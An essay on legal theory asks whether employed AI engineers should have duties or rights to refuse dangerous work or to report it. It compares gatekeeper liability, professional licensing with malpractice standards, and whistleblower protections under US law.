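# Employed AI engineers as gatekeepers: duties to refuse and duties to report

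## Gatekeeping and whistleblowing as two kinds of legal duty

Gatekeeper liability is legal liability for failing to stop misconduct that one could have stopped by withholding cooperation the wrongdoer needed. It falls mostly on outside firms that serve large companies, such as the auditors who approve a company's accounts and the investment banks that sell its shares. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Corporate lawyers have debated both for some forty years. The debate now extends to AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, because the engineers working on a dangerous project may be the first to notice the danger. Unlike most gatekeepers, these engineers are employees of the company.

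Suppose an AI engineer has to finish a training run, the weeks of computation in which a model learns from data. Tests on the half-trained model have persuaded her that the finished one will be dangerous, but her manager wants it finished anyway. She can decline the work, tell someone such as a director, a regulator or a journalist, do both, or do neither and let the run go on. Legislators can attach consequences to each choice separately. They can punish her for continuing, punish her for keeping quiet, or only forbid her employer to retaliate if she declines or speaks. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these options comes from two articles that Reinier Kraakman, a professor at Harvard Law School, wrote in 1984 and 1986 with accountants and lawyers in mind.

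### Why the law reaches past the main wrongdoer

Fines and damages are weak deterrents for the many wrongdoers who cannot pay them or do not expect to be caught. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey, starts with an employee who causes a large accident. The damages far exceed her savings, so the threat of them does little to make her careful. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The standard answer is to make the employer pay for the harm, but the company may have too little money as well. Senior managers who see bankruptcy coming may also lie to investors to keep their jobs a little longer, and a penalty on the company will hardly deter them. Kraakman's 1984 article treated personal liability for the people around a company as a backstop for cases like these, where liability on the company alone is too weak.

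In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He compared such people to police officers on the beat. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to penalise employers who hire illegal immigrants.

These third parties can also be easier to deter than the wrongdoer. *The New Corporate Gatekeeper* (Henning, 2017) quotes law professor John Coffee's argument that a gatekeeper gains little or nothing from the client's crime, whereas the managers may profit handsomely from it. A threat too weak to deter the managers may therefore deter their auditor.

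Third parties can interfere with misconduct in two ways, and Kraakman's definition of gatekeeper liability covers only one. It applies to private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". A gatekeeper can do this because the wrongdoers need that cooperation. The auditor is the standard case. Van Loo notes in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) that a listed company in the United States must obtain a certified accountant's approval before releasing its annual report. The auditor can therefore block the report by refusing to sign.

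A whistleblower passes on information rather than withholding cooperation, so the misconduct continues until whoever receives the information decides to step in. The two methods therefore have almost opposite practical requirements. A refusal works only if the wrongdoer cannot do without the person refusing, but she does not have to convince anyone that she is right. A report can come from an easily replaced junior employee or someone who has already left, but it works only if it persuades a reader who is able and willing to intervene.

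Kraakman divided gatekeepers into bouncers and chaperones. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains that bouncers turn people away on a simple test, while chaperones watch and influence a client through a long, close relationship. A shop assistant who refuses to sell alcohol to a child is a bouncer, and a company's regular law firm is a chaperone. Zittrain lists the whistleblower as a third role, but Van Loo reads Kraakman as contrasting whistleblowers with gatekeepers, which fits the definition better. The engineer is as close to the work as a chaperone, since she builds the system herself, but she lacks a chaperone's standing because she takes orders from the party she would have to watch.

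### Kraakman's four conditions

Knowing about misconduct, or standing near it, is not enough to justify liability. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain reproduces from the 1986 article.

There must be "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If legislators could solve the problem by raising the fine on the company, they would have no reason to involve anyone else. The condition holds where the wrongdoer cannot pay or is very hard to catch, or where no court would impose a penalty large enough to work. For an AI developer, the condition depends largely on whether the harm could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

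Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must also be absent or too weak. Auditors and investment banks have a reputation to protect, and if investors punished every careless approval by avoiding that firm's clients, legal liability would add little. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, doubts that reputation works this well. A gatekeeper weighs the gain from a false approval now against a loss of reputation later, just as the company selling the shares does, and Partnoy finds it odd that scholars trust reputation to discipline the gatekeeper but not the company. An engineer has a conscience and a reputation among her colleagues, but nobody outside the company decides whether to buy its product based on her approval, so she faces little of the market pressure that is supposed to keep auditors honest.

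The next and most demanding condition is that the law has gatekeepers "who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. Gatekeepers must be both able and willing to prevent it. An auditor who is willing to refuse cannot prevent misconduct if the company can hire a more obliging auditor the same week, and even an auditor the company could not replace will not prevent it if he is too afraid of losing the fee. In the 1998 survey, Kraakman wrote that when misconduct is deliberate, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around the honest gatekeepers.

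Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. An auditor is already examining the company's books, so looking harder adds relatively little cost. Partnoy describes a harder case, in which managers at the food company Aurora Foods allegedly disabled their auditors' software and kept a second set of books. No affordable amount of checking would have found that fraud, so no threat of liability would have helped. Whether an engineer could detect misconduct at reasonable cost similarly depends on how much of a large AI system one person can inspect.

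Kraakman also argued that when the law requires advisers to police their clients, even honest clients become more careful about what they disclose. An AI developer could likewise respond to a liability rule by showing its engineers less, which would harm ordinary safety work as well as the detection of misconduct.

The four conditions are hard to satisfy together, and gatekeeper liability must also be compared with its alternatives. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) points out that this liability only supplements the liability of the individual wrongdoer and the company. Its defenders therefore have to show that the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives do. Tuch thinks this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove to policymakers who are wary of new liability. Anyone who proposes extending gatekeeper liability to employed engineers has to prove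 the same thing, and also faces a difficulty that does not arise with auditors.

### Why an employee fits awkwardly

In the 1984 passage that Henning quotes, Kraakman's examples of gatekeepers came from outside the company: outside directors, lawyers, accountants and investment bankers. He observed that legislators had used gatekeepers mainly against wrongs in transactions such as the sale of securities, and less against "wrongdoing that occurs wholly within the bowels of the firm". The strategy fits transactions better because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to deal with outsiders, and the law can put a gatekeeper between them. But an AI developer's own staff can carry out a training run on the developer's own or rented machines without any outside professional's approval.

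Employment also reverses the direction of control. According to the 1998 survey, a gatekeeper's main tool is the power to withhold goods or services from the other party, and an employer's is the threat of dismissal. When the gatekeeper is an employee, the company has the stronger tool, because she can refuse to work on one project but the company can end her whole salary.

Outside gatekeepers also face pressure. Van Loo describes an order by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that required Facebook to hire an auditor of its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse approval, and the order did not stop Facebook from responding by hiring a different auditor. An employed engineer faces the same kind of pressure, but much more of it. Coffee's argument for trusting gatekeepers assumes a firm with many clients, which would be foolish to ruin its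 reputation for one that provides a small share of its revenue. An employee gets all their income from one employer. Stephen Pepper, a legal ethics scholar whom Henning quotes, describes in-house lawyers as having "very limited short-term mobility and just the one client".

Some definitions of a gatekeeper exclude employees. Coffee's covers only "independent professionals", and an employed engineer is plainly not independent. Kraakman's 1986 definition requires only that the person be able to disrupt the misconduct. Kim (2016), in *Inside Lawyers*, considers whether in-house lawyers should see themselves as gatekeepers, obliged to disrupt serious misconduct by senior managers, including the chief executive. Kraakman's wider definition is more useful here because it leaves open to evidence whether employees can be gatekeepers, while Coffee's rules them out from the start.

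In-house lawyers seem to be better gatekeepers than their position would suggest. Kim's review of the research, quoted in Mondaq's *Professor Asks the Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role*, found mixed evidence that leaned towards the view that general counsel, the heads of companies' legal departments, are effective though conflicted gatekeepers. They seem willing to stop serious illegality but tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct short of it. The thinner evidence on outside lawyers suggested that they may press their clients less. One reason, according to Langevoort (2019) in *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?*, is that clients pay the bills and competition among skilled law firms pushes them to go along with what clients want. He sees some hope in general counsel, but thinks it depends heavily on how the company governs itself.

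So being an employee does not by itself rule out gatekeeping. But a general counsel is a senior officer with authority over a department, and the legal profession already has rules about what lawyers may help a client do. A mid-level engineer on a large technical team has neither advantage, so the findings about general counsel probably apply better to senior technical managers than to such an engineer.

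In his 1984 work, Kraakman did apply the gatekeeper strategy inside the company, to managers and directors whom the law bars the company from indemnifying (promising to pay their legal costs, damages or fines). Without that bar, the employer ends up paying for their personal liability. US law has been cautious about imposing such liability even on directors. Hamdani and Kraakman (2006), in *Rewarding Directors*, report the usual explanation, that directors who feared liability would hesitate to serve or would avoid worthwhile risks. A director can at least vote against a project or call for the dismissal of the executive who runs it. An engineer with the same liability would have far fewer options beyond refusing to work.

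### Duties and rights, inside and outside the company

Refusing and reporting can each be a duty or a right. A refusal duty is a legal or professional duty not to perform, sign or continue certain work. A reporting duty is a legal or professional duty to disclose suspected danger or wrongdoing, inside the company or to an outside body. A refusal right or a reporting right leaves the choice to the person and protects her from retaliation if she refuses or reports. US law has examples of all four.

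| | Refusing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Section 11 of the Securities Act: an underwriter (a bank that sells a company's new securities) owes damages to investors if the registration document was false, unless it had investigated and reasonably believed the document true | Lawyers' conduct rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): a lawyer who finds evidence of serious misconduct at a client company must report it to the company's senior officers and, if they do not respond properly, to its board |
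| Right | Surface Transportation Assistance Act: a trucking company may not punish a driver for refusing to drive when the trip would break a federal safety rule | Dodd-Frank Act: an employee may take evidence of securities violations straight to the SEC and may sue an employer who retaliates |

Section 11 in effect creates a duty to refuse, although it contains no order to do so. An underwriter that cannot satisfy itself about the document can escape the risk only by staying out of the sale. The duty binds an outsider, which is typical of this cell. The exceptions tend to follow a pattern that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, in which a statute attaches the duty to a registered individual and the company can deliver the regulated service only through that person. Under such a statute, an employee's refusal does stop the company from delivering the service, but no comparable rule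 covers the engineer with the training run.

The truck driver's protection comes closest to what an AI engineer might want. It covers a driver who refuses to drive because of a reasonable fear that a defective vehicle will seriously injure the driver or the public. To be protected on that ground, however, the driver must first have reported the defect to the employer and asked for it to be corrected.

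A duty lets an engineer say she had no choice, whereas a right leaves her to explain why she chose to refuse or report. That may help her in a tense meeting, but a duty also exposes her to punishment if she stays silent or misjudges the danger. A legislator who wants more refusals or reports has to decide whether engineers are already willing and need only protection, or whether they need a legal obligation to act.

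A duty to report also requires a choice about who receives the report. An internal report goes to a manager, the legal department or the board, who can stop the work the same day but may also have ordered it. Internal reporting failed at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Henning recounts how Sherron Watkins, a vice president, wrote to the chief executive that she feared a wave of accounting scandals. He passed the matter to the company's regular law firm, which had helped to design some of the transactions, on terms that ruled out second-guessing the auditors. The firm found nothing that called for a fuller investigation, and Enron failed within months.

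A report outside the company avoids that conflict of interest but is riskier for the person who makes it. The SEC's rules reflect this difference by requiring lawyers to report up the ladder inside the company, but letting them choose whether to then report to the SEC. An in-house lawyer who went to the SEC would probably lose the job, and Henning found no reported case of a lawyer who had done so over a company's objection. The SEC once proposed requiring lawyers both to withdraw from the work and to tell the agency that they had withdrawn for professional reasons. It dropped this "noisy withdrawal" rule because of fierce opposition from the bar.

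The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took the opposite approach by offering money and legal protection to employees who go directly to the SEC. The Supreme Court later held, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), that the Act's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Both statutes deal with fraud and the deception of investors. Van Loo's *A Public Calling for Private Employees* argues more broadly that the law protects whistleblowers best when their reports help shareholders. A report about a training run that endangers the public but enriches the company does not fit that description, unless the company has also misled its investors about the run.

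A duty to report to an outside body need not include a duty to refuse. Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that borrows from the rules against money laundering. Banks, law firms and accountants would have to report any suspicious client conduct to a regulator, but they would not also have to disrupt the transaction. Section 11 requires more of an underwriter. A bank that reported its suspicions and then sold the securities without a proper investigation could still owe investors damages. Like the Gadinis and Mangels proposal, a statute could require the engineer to report the training run but leave her free to finish it.

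Current proposals for employed AI engineers divide into three positions. One would license engineers and give them a duty to refuse, so that a developer could not do certain work without a licensed person's cooperation. Another would give engineers a duty or a protected right to report. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of leading AI companies joined other researchers in calling for "A Right to Warn", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers. The third would make the company liable for harm that any employee causes in its business, and leave the company to control its own staff. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares several ways of designing such liability. The choice among these positions depends largely on whether an engineer whose income comes from a single employer will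 refuse when it matters, whether a refusal stops the work or a colleague or an AI system finishes it, and whether one engineer sees enough of the whole system to know which work to refuse.

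## The case for licensing AI engineers so that they can refuse

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes a detailed proposal for giving AI engineers a duty to refuse. Sharma argues that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products, and that engineers who break the profession's standards should risk losing their licence. Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that people have argued for decades about whether software engineers should need a licence, as lawyers and architects do.

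Sharma traces harmful AI to engineers who lack the skill to do better or whose employers tell them not to. In her opening example, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and managing Covid-19 within months, and some went from construction to use in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the training and testing and judged none of the tools ready for patients, but hospitals were already using them. Better education might have prevented the errors that came from ignorance, but an engineer who knew that a tool was not ready, and whose employer wanted to sell it anyway, needed a way to refuse.

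Sharma doubts that regulators or courts can solve the problem alone. Regulators lack the expertise to write detailed rules and cannot update them quickly enough, and victims struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, a shorter statement of the case, Sharma (2023) also considers whether boards and executives make the real decisions. She replies that these leaders lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a plan is feasible or wise, or how long it should take.

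### From the licence to the refusal

Congress would start by creating a federal licensing board. Sharma prefers a national board to fifty state ones because AI products cross state lines easily. Applicants would have to demonstrate competence. She also wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which very few now require.

The board and the professional associations would then write practice standards, which Sharma wants to be far more specific than a code of ethics. Her model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism.

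The licensing board would enforce the standards through discipline. If an engineer failed to check training data for bias or privacy violations, a colleague or a member of the public could complain to the board, which could fine her, restrict her work, or suspend or revoke her licence. They could complain before anyone had been harmed, which matters for a dangerous training run because punishment may be useless by the time the first injury occurs.

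People who suffer harm could also sue the engineer for malpractice, the failure of a professional to meet the profession's standard of care. Courts once let only clients sue, but gradually extended the right to some third parties whose losses the professional could have foreseen. Professionals cannot escape this liability to third parties by contract, and Sharma expects it to make engineers think about people who never bought the product. She adds that victims could more easily trace a harm to its cause if the standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors do in consultation notes.

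A licensed engineer could refuse an order on the grounds that it would make her commit malpractice. Sharma told a Fordham blog that the engineer could say to her employer, "I can't do that thing you want me to do". Sharma compares this to medicine, where a hospital cannot demand that a doctor see twice as many patients in a day if that would mean giving them substandard care. Sharma's AI example is open release, in which a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. If the profession prohibited releasing highly capable models this way because it was against the public interest, Meta could not force its engineers to do it.

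Some refusals would cover a whole kind of product. Sharma suggests that engineers might decline to build software that claims to read job applicants' personalities, which some scholars regard as modern phrenology. They might also decline to build facial recognition for the police until officers learn to use it properly. Government auditors found that only 5% of the 200 FBI agents with access to the technology had completed the training for it. The American Medical Association already has a rule of this kind for doctors, which forbids its members to assist in torture.

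The open-release rule would be easier to use than the rule about overworked doctors. A doctor who refuses extra patients has to show that care would suffer, but an engineer who cites the ban on open release has nothing to prove, because everyone can see whether a company has published a model. An engineer who wants to stop a training run would, like the doctor, have to show that harm would follow, which is harder when the harm she fears has never happened before.

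### Why a duty can protect the person who obeys it

Licensing lets a board punish an engineer for obeying an order that her manager can already dismiss her for refusing. The case for licensing depends on the board's threat weakening the manager's, though threatening a weak employee with liability may seem a perverse way to help her.

Without a refusal duty, a manager can treat an engineer's objection as a personal scruple and give the work to a colleague who does not share it. Under a licensing law, anyone who could lawfully take over the work would hold the same licence and risk losing it for the same act. If the company dismissed the first engineer, it would lose an employee and still not get the work done. A licence could therefore meet Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers must not be able to contract around honest gatekeepers.

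The duty also changes the engineer's own calculation. Suppose refusing would cost her half a year's pay while she looked for another job, and losing her licence would cost her ten years' pay. Leaving conscience aside, obeying has the higher expected cost once the chance that the board revokes her licence for it exceeds 5% (half a year divided by ten years). Her manager can do the same sum and may decide not to give the order.

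But if the chance of losing the licence is only 1%, obeying costs her a tenth of a year's pay on average, while refusing costs half a year's pay. So the protection depends on enforcement, and Sharma herself reports that state medical boards tolerate low-quality care because they are understaffed and poorly funded. She would give the AI board ample money and open proceedings, and would have a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

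Insurance is meant to bring the employer onto the engineer's side. Hospitals usually pay for their doctors' malpractice cover, and Sharma expects AI companies to do the same, partly because engineers are scarce enough to insist on it. A victim could then collect from an insurer even if the engineer couldn't pay a judgment. The company would also have a financial reason not to give orders that lead to claims. Sharma points to hospitals that review patient deaths, partly to check that malpractice was not the cause.

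Malpractice insurance bought by the employer has much the same effect on the engineer as indemnification. If someone else pays the damages, she has little reason to refuse because of them. An insurer cannot restore her licence, however, so the threat of losing it still falls on her personally. Malpractice suits would therefore mainly influence the company, while professional discipline would mainly influence the engineer. A statute that created the suits but left out the discipline would come close to ordinary company liability, except that the company would pay through insurance premiums.

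### What would count as malpractice

Licensing helps an engineer refuse only if she can say with some confidence what malpractice is. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, explained the legal test in a column for Communications of the ACM, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry is careless. A home inspector who followed the industry's standard checklist can still lose if the jury thinks the checklist was deficient. Doctors and lawyers are instead judged by the customary standard of care. Under that standard, the jury may ask only whether the defendant followed practices that others in the profession accept, not whether those practices are reasonable.

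Sharma presents the customary care test as a benefit to engineers. AI systems will sometimes fail even when their builders have been careful, and a jury that sees only the failure may assume negligence. Under the test, an engineer may even follow a minority view if responsible experts support it. Sharma's example is an engineer who thinks AI systems should only quote identifiable sources word for word.

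The same tolerance weakens the engineer's grounds for refusing. Suppose she thinks the half-trained model is too dangerous to finish, but her manager finds several respected researchers who consider the tests inconclusive. Finishing the run is then not malpractice, because one accepted school of thought would permit it, and she can no longer refuse on the ground that the order would force her to commit malpractice. That argument works well only against conduct that every responsible school condemns. A doctor with twice as many patients as she can safely treat may be able to meet that test, but an engineer worried about a new kind of danger often will not, unless the board has written a specific prohibition like the one on open release.

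A standard based on customary care can also protect companies in a careless industry. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing Choi's work for the legal scholarship review journal Jotwell, imagines a suit against OpenAI over harms that the company had identified in advance. A jury applying reasonable care could find OpenAI's precautions inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it did far more than most comparable companies, even if customary precautions were minimal. A federal appeals court that allowed a malpractice claim over a computer system in 1989 likewise remarked that a breach of a professional standard is harder to prove than a breach of ordinary care.

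In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that disagreement among experts is a reason for a customary care standard, because it leaves a jury with no uniform rule to apply. He thinks the standard suits an occupation if its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if serious harm is unavoidable even when they are competent, and if society cannot do without the service. This differs from Sharma's description of Choi as sceptical about a professional standard for AI engineers because the field is young and has no consensus on standards.

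Choi thinks AI work currently meets the conditions about judgement and unavoidable harm, but only narrowly. He suspects that the need for judgement will shrink, because engineers choose from a fairly small set of settings that have worked before and can measure a model's errors more systematically than those of conventional software. If experts come to agree on baseline practices, courts can go back to asking whether an engineer took reasonable care.

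Choi's larger doubt is whether society needs the service. He compares AI to early aviation, which lawmakers considered so hazardous that aircraft manufacturers and operators had to pay for crashes no matter how careful they had been. He recommends the same strict liability for AI until people depend on it. AI services were just entering common use when Choi wrote in 2024, so the comparison is weaker now. He also asks why the law should let AI experts govern themselves when many of the field's most prominent figures doubted that self-governance could work.

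The lack of agreed standards is still a problem for licensing, though not quite the one Choi raises, because a board cannot fairly take away a licence for breaking a rule that nobody has written. Sharma argues that the field's immaturity is the reason to license it, because licensing would force engineers to produce the standards. She cites medicine in the United States, where perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write. A wave of malpractice suits pushed doctors to campaign for compulsory licences, and medical schools brought in longer courses and harder entrance exams. She also says that AI already has some usable standards, such as testing data for bias and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

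The history of medicine supports her only in part. The schools that lengthened their courses also began to teach bacteriology, and a rule about sterilising instruments is much easier to write and defend once doctors know what germs do. Licensing can spread knowledge that the best practitioners already have and make the others use it. Licensing would probably have helped with the Covid tools, whose faults were basic. But a licensing board cannot supply scientific results that nobody has found, and engineers have no agreed test for when a half-trained model is too dangerous to finish.

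Choi observes that only a handful of organisations have had the computing power to build the most advanced models. If most of the relevant experts work for those organisations, the professional customs that the standards record will look a lot like their employers' habits. Sharma wants members of the public on the board as well as engineers. That would help with rules the board writes itself, but it would help less in a malpractice trial, where most of the expert witnesses would come from the same few companies.

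### What courts have done with software malpractice claims

American courts could have created software malpractice without a licensing law, but they have mostly declined to. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) collects the cases. In 1986, however, an Indiana court compared a customer who commissions software to a client seeking a lawyer's advice, and held the developer to a higher standard than the seller of an ordinary product. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), an appeals court also held computer consultants from an accounting firm to a professional standard because of their superior knowledge.

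Other courts did not follow. In 1992 a federal judge in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* listed features of a profession that software development lacked, including compulsory licences, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software-testing specialist, counted between one and five successful malpractice cases against developers in the country, depending on the definition, although people kept telling him that developers were sued for malpractice "all the time" (Kaner 1996). A later version of his article quotes a court's remark that no Michigan court had held computer consultants to be professionals who could be sued for malpractice.

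In 2014 a judge called this pattern the overwhelming majority view. The agricultural company Monsanto had accused a software developer of professional negligence for failing to deliver a working product on time. In *Superior Edge, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota permanently dismissed that claim but let the rest of Monsanto's case continue. The judge reasoned, in a passage Tobey quotes, that Missouri law, which governed the claim, generally confines professional negligence to fields that the state licenses.

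Sharma says that courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers until the law requires a licence, and the Minnesota judge gave almost exactly that reason. Choi argues that licences are neither necessary nor sufficient, since courts applied the doctrine to doctors before medicine had most of its modern institutions. He would recognise software work as a profession first and expect a stronger code of ethics to follow. Choi may explain the doctrine's origins better, but Sharma's account is a safer guide to what an American court would do next.

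Tobey thinks AI could change the courts' minds without a new statute. As software takes over work that doctors and accountants used to do, he expects judges to look for the nearest responsible human, who may be the programmer. Recent litigation has also relied on product liability. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. She argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, and in May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case. A defective product claim is brought against the company, and the victim does not need to show which engineer fell below a professional standard.

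The older cases were mostly disputes between businesses about systems that arrived late or did not work. None tested whether an employed engineer could cite the threat of malpractice to refuse an order from her employer.

### Who would need a licence

A licence makes an engineer hard to replace only for tasks that the law reserves to licence holders. Sharma is sure that training a model should count as AI engineering and thinks configuring one probably should. She leaves open whether collecting training data or testing the finished model would count, and would let the board decide because definitions in a statute go out of date. The board could also create different grades of licence, just as nurse practitioners are now licensed to do work that only doctors could once do.

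The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can give any task outside the definition of licensed work to someone with no duty to refuse. If testing needed no licence, for example, a developer could reassign an engineer who kept finding dangers and give her tests to unlicensed staff. But requiring a licence for testing would mean that the board had to license a large and varied workforce, including people who test models only occasionally.

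Sharma would exempt engineers in research laboratories and open-source communities, because they do not build systems for public use. She compares them to medical researchers, who are not practising medicine. She also uses the exemption to answer the complaint that licensing would stifle innovation. She told the Fordham interviewer that she would accept fewer products on the market as long as research stayed free.

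For the engineer with the dangerous training run, a lot depends on how the board would read that exemption. If her company plans to sell the finished model, she is probably doing commercial AI engineering from the first day. But the company could argue that the run is research until it decides to release a product, and a model meant only for internal use might never count as a product. A model can be dangerous before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it. A wider exemption would strengthen Sharma's answer on innovation, but the licence would then cover less of the stage at which this engineer wants to refuse.

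Legislators could instead require a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing power, whatever its purpose. Sharma objects to such thresholds in existing AI rules because, she says, none of the widely available models met them when legislators adopted the rules, although many of those models were already causing harm. A threshold might still suit a narrower licence for the largest runs, meant to prevent a few very large harms and leaving ordinary product failures to other rules.

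The open-source exemption also leaves a gap in her Meta example. A professional ban on releasing capable models would bind Meta's licensed staff but not unlicensed volunteers who published their own models. Few volunteers can afford to train a very large model, so the gap is smaller for the models that worry people most.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing say that professions use it to keep competitors out and prices up, without improving the service. Good examples include American states that have licensed hair braiders, and cosmetologists, who need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. By Sharma's own account, doctors who controlled licensing boards also limited entry to medicine and insisted on being involved in care that did not need them.

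Sharma accepts part of this criticism. She thinks critics rely too much on extreme cases, and notes that even they approve of licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of what they buy, as with AI. To keep the profession from controlling its own licensing board, she would give at least half the seats to people who do not practise AI engineering, and the Federal Trade Commission could bring antitrust cases against a board that restricted entry without good reason. But the outside members would need to know enough to challenge the engineers, and such people may be hard to find, since Sharma's case for licensing begins with how few people outside the industry understand the technology.

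The critics' examples mostly concern workers who shut out other workers. Large AI companies could also benefit from licensing if it made staff scarcer and more expensive, because start-ups would struggle more with the extra cost. Sharma argues that licensing individuals would have the opposite effect. When the law licenses companies or models, talented people have to work at the firms that hold the permits. But an engineer keeps a personal licence when she leaves, and she can show it to investors and clients if she sets up a rival.

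That is plausible for a small firm that builds medical or legal products on someone else's model, but less so for companies that train the largest models. Sharma cites estimates that training one system cost about $4 million when she wrote and could cost as much as $500 million within ten years. An engineer who resigned over a dangerous training run could keep her licence, but she would still need to raise a great deal of money to compete with her former employer.

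## The case for asking engineers to report instead

An engineer can report a dangerous training run even if the company could easily replace her, as long as she has seen the test results. She also needs less evidence than she would to refuse under Sharma's licensing scheme, because she can report a suspicion and leave someone else to check it. Ideally that person works for a regulator that can demand the company's records, call in other experts and order the company to stop.

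A mistaken report also does less harm than a mistaken refusal. Suppose engineers who worry about a training run are right one time in ten. If every worried engineer could stop the work by refusing, nine harmless projects would stop for each dangerous one. If they all reported instead, nine companies would have to answer questions about harmless projects, and the regulator could still stop the dangerous one.

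Deborah DeMott points out in *Whistleblowers* (2021) that employees pick up much of their information as a by-product of their ordinary work, so it costs them little. Short-sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, also have a motive to expose fraud, but as outsiders they spend more to get evidence and have to risk their own capital.

### Why Van Loo prefers engineers to compliance staff

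*A Public Calling for Private Employees* argues that regulators should rely as far as they can on people like this engineer. Van Loo (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, calls them core employees, meaning low- and mid-level staff, such as scientists, programmers and sales agents, whose jobs are not about the law. American regulators have relied more on compliance officers, whose job is to check that the company obeys the law. The United States had about 384,000 compliance officers in 2023, over 40% more than in 2016.

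Part of the argument is that engineers have the expertise. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US regulator of large technology companies, has just over 1,000 employees, fewer than 50 of them computer engineers, while Meta alone has more than 70,000 staff. A compliance officer inside the company is closer to the technology than the Commission is, but engineers still have to explain it to her. Van Loo concedes that core employees know less law and will miss some violations. Knowing less law matters less for a dangerous training run, where the hard part is understanding the tests.

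Van Loo also distrusts compliance departments. At Wells Fargo, which opened millions of fake customer accounts, and at Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing, compliance and personnel staff worked to keep information from regulators and made employees afraid to speak. Four notorious scandals are a poor sample, though, because nobody writes about the frauds that compliance officers prevented. Van Loo also cites a study that found corporate crime rising since 2008, a period when compliance departments were growing quickly. But companies may have hired more compliance staff because prosecutors were finding more crime.

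The stronger part of the argument is that being able to report outside the company gives an engineer more power inside it. Managers can ignore an employee who objects internally, but ignoring her becomes risky if they know she can go to a regulator. Van Loo therefore treats whistleblowing as the final stage of an internal argument. A good outside channel can change how a company behaves even if its engineers hardly ever use it, and an engineer whose managers listen can stay in her job and object again next time.

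Most of Van Loo's proposals would make it easier for regulators and employees to talk to each other. Companies usually choose which employees meet an inspector, and the blood-testing company Theranos used this to hide staff during scheduled inspections. One investment firm's training materials "strictly prohibited" employees from contacting a regulator without approval. Van Loo would forbid such rules, as the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already do, and would make companies tell staff that confidentiality agreements do not cover reports to regulators. Agencies would open confidential tip lines for employees. Inspectors could also ask for a list of core employees and pick some at random for voluntary, anonymous conversations about what they had seen others do.

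Random interviews would work well at an AI developer. If an inspector talks to twenty engineers chosen at random, their managers cannot easily tell which of them raised a concern, and none of the engineers has to contact the inspector first. But these interviews would work only if a regulator already had a reason to visit AI developers.

The legal proposals would give engineers a right to report and better channels for doing so, without obliging them to report. Van Loo hopes that employees will come to see themselves as having duties to the public, but expects this to happen through a change in norms.

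### How often employees reveal wrongdoing

Van Loo quotes a claim by Jonathan West and James Bowman that employees detect and prevent more crime than regulators, police and auditors combined. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found a smaller share for employees in major frauds at American companies. DeMott reports that employees, the media and industry regulators together accounted for 43% of the detections. Employees alone accounted for about 17%. These figures cannot include frauds that never came to light. The two claims may be compatible, since a colleague can notice a small theft more easily than a fraud organised by the chief executive.

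In a survey that Van Loo cites, 86% of employees who had seen misconduct in 2020 said they had reported it. Employees overwhelmingly report inside the company, and most of those who eventually go to an outside body have reported internally first. An outside channel for AI engineers would therefore mainly receive concerns that a manager had already heard and dismissed.

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu (2023) found that companies became less likely to commit securities fraud after the Dodd-Frank Act offered whistleblowers rewards and confidentiality. The improvement seemed to come from companies with poor controls, which set up better hotlines and appointed directors who knew more about auditing. This supports Van Loo's view that an outside channel strengthens people inside. But the Act introduced money and confidentiality together, and the SEC's average payment to a successful whistleblower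 is $6.2 million, so the result is weak evidence of what a confidential channel would do without the money.

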